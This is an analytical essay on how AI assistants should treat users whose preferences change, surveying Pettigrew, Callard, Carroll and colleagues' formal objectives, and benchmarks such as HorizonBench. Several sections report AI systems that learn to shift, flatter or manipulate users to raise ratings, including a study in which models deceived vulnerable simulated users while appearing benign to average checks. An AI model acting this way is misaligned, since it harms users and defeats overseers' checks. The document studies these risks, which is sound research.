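Ruth has that latitude when she decides for herself. If an assistant decides, somebody else has to choose the weight, and Pettigrew's argument doesn't give a developer the right to do so. A developer who set the present self's weight at 40% for everyone would move many reluctant people into jobs like Ruth's, and a developer who earned a fee from employers would have a reason to choose that setting. If the assistant tried to infer Ruth's weight from her pension contributions, it would learn little about how she would treat a later self with different values, because she expects the self she is saving for to share most of her values.

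The assistant would do better to tell Ruth that the partnership comes out ahead only if her present view gets less than about 43% of the weight, and ask whether that seems right. She may reply that only her present view counts. Pettigrew would probably say that she was neglecting something like a moral duty to her later self, but an assistant that enforced this duty would be overruling her decision about her own life.

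### Whether the scores share a scale

This arithmetic assumes that the partner's 9 is on the same scale as present Ruth's 2. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* calls such comparisons "a notorious challenge for social choice theory" and leaves them aside. Pettigrew tries to make them, measuring how strongly someone wants an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. But this method leaves the zero and the unit of each scale arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

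When a group chooses between options that won't change its members' values, a mistake about one member's zero doesn't change which option ranks highest, because it adds the same amount to every option. The mistake can change Ruth's choice, because the partner's scale affects only one of her two options. If the partner's zero is off by 2, so that her 9 should be a 7, the threshold falls from 3/7 to 1/5.

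One repair is to score everybody's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects it with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible fates. Each new horror becomes his 0, so the score of a lemon ice cream goes up although he likes it no better. Another repair is to find something that both selves value equally. But once Ruth is a partner, even eating an ice cream is part of a partner's life, and she values that whole life differently.

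Pettigrew proposes comparing differences in value. After some years as a partner, Ruth might judge that the job had risen in value to her by as much as she once thought a free Friday would add to it. Two suitable comparisons of this kind would fix both the zero and the unit. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them, and he may be right, but Ruth could do so only after some years in the job. Until then, she would have to rely on what existing partners remember about how they changed. An assistant should therefore give her a range for the threshold, such as 1/5 to 3/7, and explain why it can't be more exact.

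### Desires she has given up

Ruth once wanted to be a partner more than anything. Most people think such a desire no longer matters once it is gone. The philosopher Richard Hare asked whether a classical scholar offered a job as a train driver should give any weight to having wanted it as a small boy. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago.

Some desires are conditional on our still having them. If Ruth wanted soup yesterday, she wanted it only for as long as she felt like soup. But Parfit noted that his youthful desire to be a poet was not conditional in this way. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) discusses the theory that each of us should do whatever is best for himself, giving equal weight to every part of his future. Someone who defends this theory by saying that the timing of a desire doesn't matter will find it hard to dismiss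 desires merely because they are past. A defender who says instead that only present desires count can dismiss Ruth's old ambition, but must also dismiss the gladness Ruth might feel if she became a partner.

Philosophers disagree about whether fulfilling a past desire benefits anyone. *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* argues that it benefits the person as she was. The argument starts from the fact that many desires are satisfied over a stretch of time rather than in an instant. *Past Desires and Well-being* argues that anyone who equates well-being with the fulfilment of desires must deny that past desires contribute to it. Bykvist's exclusion of lives never led doesn't settle the dispute, because Ruth did lead the life in which she wanted the partnership.

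In a harder case, which Brandt attributed to Parfit and James Griffin, Bill has been proud all his life that he would face death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only present and future desires count, it seems he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew thinks Bill still holds his atheist values and that fear is interfering with his decision, so those values can explain why he shouldn't call one. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, who converts after standing for days before Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured on the way home, and may call a priest because she has really changed.

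Pettigrew argues that past selves have a claim on our present decisions because of the sacrifices they made. Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise her instruments and study, so that she could support herself while making music. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics at a university that admitted her because of that work. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own pursuits to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may reasonably let that hope influence her decision, and he thinks Blandine may let the hopes of her earlier selves influence hers. He also argues that people sometimes have an obligation to do so.

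This could change Ruth's result. If present Ruth has 60% of the weight and later Ruth has 40%, the partnership scores 4.8 and staying scores 6. But Ruth at 25, who worked every weekend to qualify, might have rated the partnership 8 and staying 3. If so, giving her a quarter of the total weight and keeping the ratio between the other two raises the partnership's score to 5.6 and lowers the score for staying to 5.25.

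The comparison with Roshni is not fully convincing, because Roshni's grandmother never abandoned her hope and Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's past selves never abandoned theirs either, since they ceased to exist while still holding it. But that reply works only if a person is a series of selves. If Blandine is one agent, she made the sacrifices herself and can decide that they are no longer worth honouring, much as she could abandon a half-built house. An assistant may remind Ruth how hard she once worked for this job. It should not add a past self to the calculation without telling her, because she may think she owes that self nothing.

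### Learning to value something

A before-and-after comparison treats the change in Ruth's values as something that happens to her. Agnes Callard writes about people who bring about such a change themselves, a process she calls aspiration. In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value music that doesn't yet move her. The student can't give the best reason for listening, because only someone who already loves the music fully grasps that reason. If she listens to get a good grade or to seem cultured, she knows these motives fall short. Callard says the student acts on proleptic reasons, meaning reasons that anticipate a value she is still learning to see.

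Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious accountant who wants a partner's salary already understands what is good about money. Ruth would be an aspirant if she suspected there was something worthwhile in building a firm and training younger people, and took on two trainees to find out what it was. Callard thinks people can also become parents through aspiration, by gradually learning to care about what parents care about. If so, reason can guide a person through a change that she can't fully evaluate at the start. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* adds that we often fail to recognise what we already care about, and that we are sometimes justified in treating our future reasons as having authority now. Ruth might learn from working with the trainees that she had always cared about teaching.

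An assistant that satisfies a person's present preferences is of little use to someone trying to acquire new ones. Suppose a man wants to learn to love string quartets but stops each one after three minutes. A music service that learned from his behaviour would classify quartets as music he dislikes and play him something else. An assistant that took his aim into account would allow for some boredom at first. It could choose a short quartet, play it again later in the week, suggest that he follow the cello, and book him a concert seat beside a friend who can explain what she hears. Her company would give him a reason to go that he already understands, while he learns to appreciate the music.

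Lang wants a personal adviser to narrow the gap between a user and the self the user hopes to become, though Lang admits that this hoped-for self may be incomplete or romanticised. This is normal for an aspirant, because a man who could say exactly what he would love about quartets would already be close to loving them. The assistant should therefore treat the user's description of his goal as a rough sketch and let him correct it as he learns. After a year, the man might say that he prefers songs and that the quartets taught him how to listen to them. An assistant that still measured his distance from the original goal would score that as a failure.

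The assistant can't be sure whether he is bored because he hasn't learned to hear the music yet or because he will never enjoy it. Telling him he'll love it later would be using the same argument a gym uses to keep a member who wants to cancel. He should be able to give up whenever he likes, even if most people in the assistant's records who reached this point came to love quartets within six months.

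## Turning a rule about changing preferences into an objective

Ruth can say how much weight her later self should get, but developers can't pause training to ask her. They often train an AI system by scoring its behaviour with a number, called a reward, and adjusting the system until it earns high scores. They therefore have to decide in advance whose opinion of the behaviour the reward represents. Carroll and colleagues, who wrote the story of Alice's two requests, built a mathematical model that makes this choice explicit and used it to compare eight options.

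### Ratings that depend on a state of mind

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of a system that makes one decision after another. An MDP has a set of states, S, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions, A. Its transition function, T, gives the probability of each next state *s*′ when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. Its reward function, R(*s*, *a*, *s*′), scores that step. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

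An ordinary MDP has a single reward function, as if the user never changed. Carroll and colleagues add a set of states of mind, Θ. A state of mind θ includes anything that affects how the user judges a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function covers changes in the user's state of mind as well as in the world, so an action can change how she will judge later actions. They call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP.

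A person in one state of mind can also rate steps that happen while she is in another. At breakfast, Alice can rate the delivery of a burger at noon, when she will crave it. At noon, she may rate the same delivery differently.

Carroll and colleagues take these ratings to be whatever a good reward-learning technique would extract from the person in that state of mind. If the technique can't separate a preference from hunger or a false belief, a change in hunger or belief counts as a change in reward. They agree that it often shouldn't, but they doubt that anyone will learn to separate preferences from these other factors reliably, or to recover one "true" reward function behind all of a person's states of mind.

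A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ is the reward function at every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach under some policy.

Treating the user's state of mind as part of the state *s* does not remove the ambiguity, because someone must still choose the objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can reproduce any objective already chosen for a DR-MDP, if each state records the whole history and the system receives its entire score at the end.

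### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state of mind. Bob rates each step as follows.

| | Do nothing | Expose him to conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see such content, even when he would believe it, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even when he wouldn't believe it. Their best policies are opposites, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

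Suppose the developer adds up the ratings that Bob gives as he lives through each step. If the system does nothing for H steps, the total is 10H. If it exposes him every time, natural Bob rates the first step −100 and influenced Bob rates each later step 100, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and exposing him totals 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten steps they are 100 and 800. With more than two steps, the system does best by turning Bob into someone he didn't want to become.

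A defender of this sum could say that if the change were that bad, natural Bob would rate it far below −100, and lower still over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings enough to outweigh natural Bob's again, and the two would keep responding to each other with more extreme ratings. The sum also assumes that both sets of ratings share a scale, which was already doubtful for Ruth and the partner she might become.

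The problem with scales can even make the system act against a preference the user holds in every mood. Suppose flattery lifts a user's mood so that she rates everything 20 points higher. In her normal mood, she rates a step without flattery 5 and a step with flattery 0. In the raised mood, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers no flattery in both moods, but over ten steps an assistant that never flatters her scores 50, while one that flatters her until the last step scores 185. Carroll and colleagues, who constructed the abstract case these numbers come from, conclude that the assistant should respect a judgment that a person holds in every state of mind.

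Another example in the paper uses exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energised Diana wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No general formula can produce both results, because the two cases are mathematically identical. The developer could add whatever distinguishes them to the model. That would work for two known cases, but an assistant that handles someone's whole life will meet many that its developer never described.

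### The reluctant poet

Scoring every step by Bob's original state of mind would protect him from the conspiracy videos, but this approach can go wrong, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

If the objective rates every step as Derek would have in his initial state of mind, the assistant gets him to become a poet and endlessly encourages him to remain one. Derek now rates each step −10, so a hundred steps would total −1,000, but the objective gives those ratings no weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that one could construct cases in which the user is arbitrarily unhappy. The assistant also changes Derek's state of mind, although the objective was appealing because an assistant that gains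 nothing from his later preferences would have no reason to alter them.

Encouraging Derek to try poetry is not obviously a mistake, since he said he wanted it more than happiness. A friend might encourage him too but, unlike this assistant, would let him stop.

A user's initial state of mind can also be bad. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer learns his reward function, the assistant will keep him that way. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the assistant will influence him again, against the wishes he has then. Learning his reward function again every few months may not help, because if the assistant has kept him in the same state of mind, he will express the same preference.

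Carroll and colleagues describe both kinds of failure in a version of the video game Overcooked, where a robot and a person cook soup together. Doing a job makes the person like it more. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions has more chances to do what she enjoys. Suppose she starts out preferring plates. If the robot maximises her ratings as she plays, it has a reason to block the plates until she switches to onions and comes to prefer them. If it serves her initial preference, it has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case she comes to like it.

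### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparison with a policy that always does nothing. Under that policy, the user's state of mind could develop in various ways, each with some probability, and they call this distribution the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the user's reward function if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it does so. The definition includes side effects, so an assistant whose only goal is to get Derek to write poems still counts as influencing him if writing them changes what he wants.

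In the table, R(θ, t) is the rating that a user in state of mind θ would give to step t. The user's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Σ means a sum over all steps. Under each objective, the assistant maximises the expected value of the sum.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing users into people who give higher ratings |
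| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | People often judge best in retrospect | Lets the assistant shape its own judge |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | An assistant that ignores later preferences should have no reason to change them | Causes lock-in, and can push users into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ of R(θ, t) averaged over the states of mind the user might have had at step t if the assistant did nothing | People change without AI, so their ratings should change too | Gives up on helping users improve on that natural course, and can still push Derek into poetry |
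| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Real-time ratings seem safe once the assistant can't influence them | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t), for the current step alone | An assistant that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Still allows influence that pays at once, and limits what the assistant can do |
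| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ⋆, t), for one chosen θ⋆ | One state of mind is the right judge | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the user |
| ParetoUD | Find a policy that every θ rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that nobody can improve for one θ without making it worse for another | Influence is acceptable if all of a person's selves welcome it | May permit only doing nothing |

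The idealised preferences discussed earlier are one candidate for the privileged θ⋆. ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency, the condition about improvements, with "unambiguous desirability", the condition that the user would not, in any reachable state of mind, prefer the assistant to have done nothing.

The optimal behaviour in the examples differs quite sharply between these objectives. Carroll and colleagues add an example of a recommender system that can show a user news or clickbait. She enjoys the clickbait more at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations. The next table gives the optimal behaviour for a Bob who starts in his natural state, for Derek, and for the clickbait user over one or two steps.

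| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Expose him | Leave him alone | Clickbait at the last step only |
| Final | Expose him | Push him until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
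| Privileged | Depends on θ⋆ | Depends on θ⋆ | Depends on θ⋆ |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Maximizing final reward leads the assistant to convert Bob even if there is only one step, because influenced Bob would rate his own conversion 100, while natural Bob would rate being left alone only 10. The result for Derek looks odd. Presumably the assistant stops at the last moment so that an ambitious Derek, who admires the poet's life, judges the years he spent disliking that life.

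Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid every result that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable here, but they do so by having the assistant do nothing, which in this example means showing news. ParetoUD can also let the assistant act. In another example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's view of which career is best depends on Taylor's state of mind, but both the would-be cook and the would-be teacher think staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may talk Taylor into either career. ParetoUD also avoids the problem with scales, because it compares ratings only within each state of mind.

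### How far ahead the assistant plans

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward for cases with two states of mind, where nothing happens by chance and one particular action changes the user permanently. If some policy earns a higher average rating per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough.

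The proof compares a fixed loss with a gain that keeps growing. Suppose an assistant would lose 600 points in Alice's ratings while talking her out of her diet, then gain 2 points a day because she is easier to please. It would break even after 300 more days, so an assistant trained to maximise her ratings over several years would talk her out of the diet. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers if the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar.

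The theorem applies equally to good influence, such as a tutor getting a pupil to enjoy French novels. It also relies on later ratings counting in full, because discounting them works much like shortening the horizon. If the developer made each day's rating count 1% less than the previous day's, Alice's 2 points a day would be worth at most 200 points in total, too few to make up for the points lost in bringing about the change.

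A shorter horizon helps in some cases. An assistant can't learn a ten-step manipulation if its training counts only the rewards from the next three steps, and a slow manipulation that it can carry out may not raise its reward before the horizon ends. But the clickbait example shows that even a one-step horizon can reward influence. The system shows clickbait because it gets a higher rating immediately, while the user's disillusionment comes after the horizon ends. With a longer horizon, the system would take that disillusionment into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted.

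In one constructed example, influencing the user scores higher than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third and one point less in each step after that. Over five steps, influence totals 4 points and doing nothing totals 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6. It stays ahead up to fifteen steps and is behind at every longer horizon. A developer who tested only short and very long horizons would therefore conclude that the system had no incentive to influence users.

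Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would watch during the session. If a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system gradually approaches the policy that maximises watch time over the whole session, even though it chooses one video at a time. Carroll and colleagues add that real platforms filter their recommendations and their users' circumstances change, so nobody knows how strong this effect is in practice.

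### Which training methods resemble which objective

Developers rarely choose one of these objectives explicitly. Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to the objectives and present the matches as interpretations that depend on simplifying assumptions.

The closest match is between real-time reward and recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn more reward. A user's click reflects what she wants at that moment, and the system maximises total clicks or a similar measure.

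Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. People compare a language model's responses after reading them, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If each fragment of text counts as a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the reader judges the response after it has affected her. That would help explain why such models flatter people. If the whole response counts as one step, it resembles myopic reward.

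A developer could instead learn a user's reward function once and then train a chatbot on long simulated conversations, which resembles optimizing the initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns from a man who currently endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was bound to question them later.

These matches assume that the system's information reveals the user's state of mind, that people in the same state of mind change in the same ways, and that training covers enough starting points. If these assumptions fail, the developer is probably training on a mixture of many people in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose. Paid annotators also often give the feedback, so the system's incentive may be to influence them rather than the eventual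 user. RLHF can fit two different objectives depending on what counts as a step, so the labels are more useful as warnings about what to test than as predictions.

Later work agrees that standard methods still leave out preference change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that preferences constantly drift and that modelling them, at best, compresses many dimensions into a single number. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says that a person's goals can shift considerably over months, but most measures and modelling techniques for language models don't represent this.

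Experimental evidence also suggests that user feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked average conversations could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence of what this kind of training rewards than of how easily real people would be manipulated or deceived.

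### Doing nothing as the standard

Several of the eight objectives compare the assistant's actions with doing nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for an assistant that runs all day. Suppose Ruth's assistant has managed her calendar for two years. Doing nothing might mean that she never had the assistant, that it stops working today, or that it keeps running but makes no suggestions. If it stopped today, she might miss appointments that she no longer writes down. Compared with that outcome, the assistant could look helpful merely because she had come to depend on it.

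The clickbait example has a similar difficulty. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as the inactive choice because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They still find the comparison useful for theory, and they think developers should be especially cautious about influence when it is hard to define doing nothing. That advice seems sensible, but it applies to nearly everything a personal assistant does.

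Even a clear baseline may not deserve to be privileged. If nobody helps a lonely man, he may become lonelier, and that is his natural reward evolution. Under constrained real-time reward, an assistant would not be allowed to change this course, even if the man would be delighted with the result.

ParetoUD would allow the change only if all his reachable states of mind agreed, so each has a veto, including those that only a manipulative assistant could produce. Suppose Bob's system could also recommend a gardening programme, which natural Bob rates 20 and influenced Bob rates −150. Natural Bob prefers it to being left alone, and he may never become a conspiracy theorist. The system still can't recommend the programme at every step, because influenced Bob prefers doing nothing, which he rates −100. The more ways a system has of corrupting its users, the more corrupted selves can veto its help,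 which seems a poor reason to withhold that help.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples establish this for those eight, since one clear failure is enough to show that a rule isn't safe everywhere. The examples don't prove that every possible objective must fail, and Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. The reward functions in their model rate steps in the world, so Bob can object to a conspiracy video but can't directly rate the change from one state of mind to another. A better objective might use such ratings. Alice's request for help against her cravings, for example, is partly about a change in her state of mind.

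Another option is to combine objectives, for example by using initial reward for Alice's pension and real-time reward for her music. This would avoid some of the failures, because locking in her playlist does less harm than locking in her religion. But someone would have to sort her life into categories, and a hobby can turn into a career. How to sort it would be another choice that can't be derived from the mathematics.

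### Work since 2024

Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows the user's reward functions and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. In practice, an assistant has to infer preferences from behaviour, and the usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people act roughly in line with what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a predictor watches a person's choices while she is still discovering which ones she finds rewarding, such as which films she likes. This would help an assistant avoid treating her early experiments as settled tastes. But she is discovering a reward function that already exists, so the model doesn't cover Derek, whose reward function changes.

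*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies lock-in across a whole society. In its simulation, each user has a set of values, and her assistant keeps a running estimate of them. Four forces act on her values: random exploration, her neighbours, feedback from her circumstances, and her assistant, which pulls her towards its estimate. Because the estimate comes from her past, an assistant that updates it slowly pulls her back towards her earlier values.

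A simplified case with no neighbours or random exploration shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the values that suit a user's circumstances move by 0.01 per step, and she closes a tenth of the gap between them and her own values at each step. Without an assistant, her lag settles at 0.1. Now suppose an assistant also pulls her a fifth of the way towards its estimate of her values at each step. Her lag settles at 0.5 if the assistant corrects 5% of the error in that estimate per step, and at 0.14 if it corrects half. The inputs are invented, but the lags follow from the equations that Tomašev and colleagues use, and their own results also favour assistants that update quickly.

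Their model also contains what they call trust traps. A user relies on her assistant more when its estimate matches her values, so the estimate and her values can stay close to each other while both lose touch with the world. High satisfaction would then indicate a problem, even though it would look like evidence that the assistant was working well.

The model assumes that each social environment has a best set of values, and that people do better as they approach it. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claim here, and that resisting one's society may sometimes be a moral necessity. If a society were becoming crueller, a user would be better for having an assistant that held her back from adapting. The simulation therefore supports a claim about how quickly people adapt, but is much weaker evidence about when they should.

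*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that inaction always passes the ParetoUD test. It proposes replacing the do-nothing baseline with a policy that designers choose, such as a human tutor's, and limiting an assistant's influence relative to that policy. This suits a teaching assistant, which is meant to change its pupils. But tutors influence their pupils in very different ways, so designers would have to decide which kind of influence to use as the baseline, a choice the do-nothing baseline was meant to avoid.

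Another approach is to protect the user's ability to pursue whatever she may come to want, which avoids having to decide which self's ratings count. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops an objective of this kind. The objective allows for the possibility that people's goals might change at any time, and averages over many possible goals instead of serving one. It also discourages the AI from trading people's power at one time too heavily against their power at another, and from fully maximizing the objective, in case the measure of power omits something important.

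*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a related measure from a list of axioms. To combine people's power P at different times, it adds terms of the form 2 to the power −ηP, discounting the later ones, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. The positive number η sets how strongly the measure penalises unequal power over time. For example, suppose η is 1 and there is no discounting. If a person has power 3 in each of two years, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8, and the score is 2. If she has power 6 in the first year and 0 in the second, the sum is just over 1, and the score is slightly below 0. Total power is the same in both cases, but an assistant using this measure would avoid giving her a year of high power that left her with no options afterwards.

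An assistant with such an objective might keep poetry open to Derek without pushing him into it. It would have more trouble with Alice's first request, for fewer options, because an objective that values her options gives it a reason to refuse.

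## Noticing that a preference has changed

A real assistant, unlike the one in Carroll and colleagues' model, has to notice when its user's preferences change, and people rarely announce that they have stopped wanting something. Suppose Ruth takes the partnership. She used to ask for long briefings before meetings, but a month into the new job she would rather have three lines. She has told the assistant about the promotion but hasn't mentioned the briefings. If it keeps sending four pages because she once asked for long briefings, it is acting on a preference she no longer has.

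### How often everyday preferences move

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often events change people's preferences. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. At each survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences, such as those about spicy food, crowds and competition. Each participant also named something new that they planned to do within two weeks, picked six preferences they thought it could change, and gave each one a score. In the following survey, they said whether the plan had gone ahead and scored the same six preferences a second time.

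Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this threshold (95% CI 13.2% to 21.9%). The share rises to 69.6% with a threshold of one point and falls to 6.6% with a threshold of four. A designer therefore has to decide how large a change must be before the assistant acts differently. Someone whose rating for spicy food rises from 5 to 6 will probably want the same dinner, but someone whose rating falls from 6 to 3 has gone from clearly liking it to mildly disliking it.

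The 17.5% doesn't show that the events caused the changes, because Li and colleagues report no comparable figure for people whose plans fell through. People also answer the same question differently on different days, even when nothing has happened. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving three points for no reason, about 18% of events would meet the test by chance, and an average of 2.2 ratings would have moved in those events. The study found 2.6, so the ratings did tend to move together. The event could explain that, but so could something unrelated, such as a bad night's sleep before the second survey.

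The study did collect data that would allow a comparison. Participants rated the 52 standing preferences at every survey, regardless of what had happened since the last one, and some reported that their planned event had been delayed or cancelled. Li and colleagues left those events out of the estimate.

The estimate also covers only preferences that participants expected the event to affect, and two weeks is too short to tell a lasting change from a passing one. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The events were planned, so the figure is little evidence about unplanned ones such as redundancy or bereavement.

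Even if the 17.5% figure is accurate, more than four in five events did not change preferences in this sense. An assistant that revised its view of Ruth's preferences after every piece of news would usually be wrong.

### A test with the old answer among the options

Real conversations don't record when a preference changed, so Li and colleagues created artificial ones. They used language models to invent 360 users, decided when each user's preferences would change and which life event would cause the change, and then generated six months of conversations to fit. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations sometimes reveal it.

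One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. She comes to prefer step-by-step plans after several events, including a fire at the restaurant. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model being tested must choose among five replies. One tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, which would have suited her in September. The correct reply gives her three steps for the debate.

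The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, and the preference has changed in 59% of them. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on histories that averaged about 163,000 tokens (fragments of text), roughly the length of a 400-page book. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, the outdated reply would make up 25% of them. Its share was higher than that for all 25 models and averaged 29.2%.

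This pull towards the old answer is consistent across models but fairly small, and it depends on which model wrote the conversations. It was 38.2% in histories written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% in those by Gemini 3 Flash, which together supply about three-quarters of the questions. Accuracy is steadier evidence, because the gap between unchanged preferences (27.9% on average) and changed ones (25.1%) was similar for all three writers. Change seems to make the questions harder, but the models also did badly when nothing had changed.

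The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer by guessing what most people would like, but it leaves many on which the most natural guess is wrong. That helps explain why ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% expected from random choice. On a looser selection of questions that at least three of the five models missed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The 52.8% score therefore doesn't estimate how often an assistant would be right about a real user.

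### Remembering and updating

A model might choose the outdated reply because it lost track of the relevant conversations in a very long history, or because it failed to draw the right conclusion from them. Li and colleagues tested these explanations on 200 questions with two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They first cut each history to the relevant conversations, which reduced the median length from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. They then added one sentence, in the user's voice, that stated the new preference.

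| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better with the shorter history, as they should have if they had merely failed to find the evidence. The added sentence raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. In this experiment, remembering means having the user's words available, and updating means concluding from them that an earlier preference no longer holds. The models had the words and could often use a new preference once the user had stated it, but they had more trouble using the fire to infer the preference for plans.

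The result is clearer for Astra than for Argon. As a control, Li and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. This left Astra's score almost unchanged but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, nearly half of what Argon gained from the real sentence. Astra still got about half the questions wrong after the user had stated the change, so updating can't be its only problem.

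Li and colleagues tested whether people could make these inferences. For 60 of the questions, they showed three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference 86.7% of the time. But the users were invented. The idea that Mei Ling's experiences would make her want plans came from a language model, and a real restaurant owner might want comforting stories even more after a fire.

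Many assistants search the history for relevant passages instead of rereading all of it. Li and colleagues tried keyword search, two versions of search by meaning, and taking the ten most recent turns. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history but only 40.3% to 42.8% with these methods. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. This makes sense because a request for a confidence jolt has little in common with a conversation about a fire. GPT-4.1 did about as well with Mem0, a system that uses a language model to write memories as conversations arrive, as it did with the full history (19.9% compared with 19.3%).

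### Other benchmarks of changing users

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ordered deliveries, used local shops and arranged travel for 56 simulated users. Between tasks, a user could gain, drop or modify a preference, and the agent had to infer the change from scattered chats and records of browsing and orders. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users whose preferences emerged and became more detailed over many conversations, but were less often replaced.

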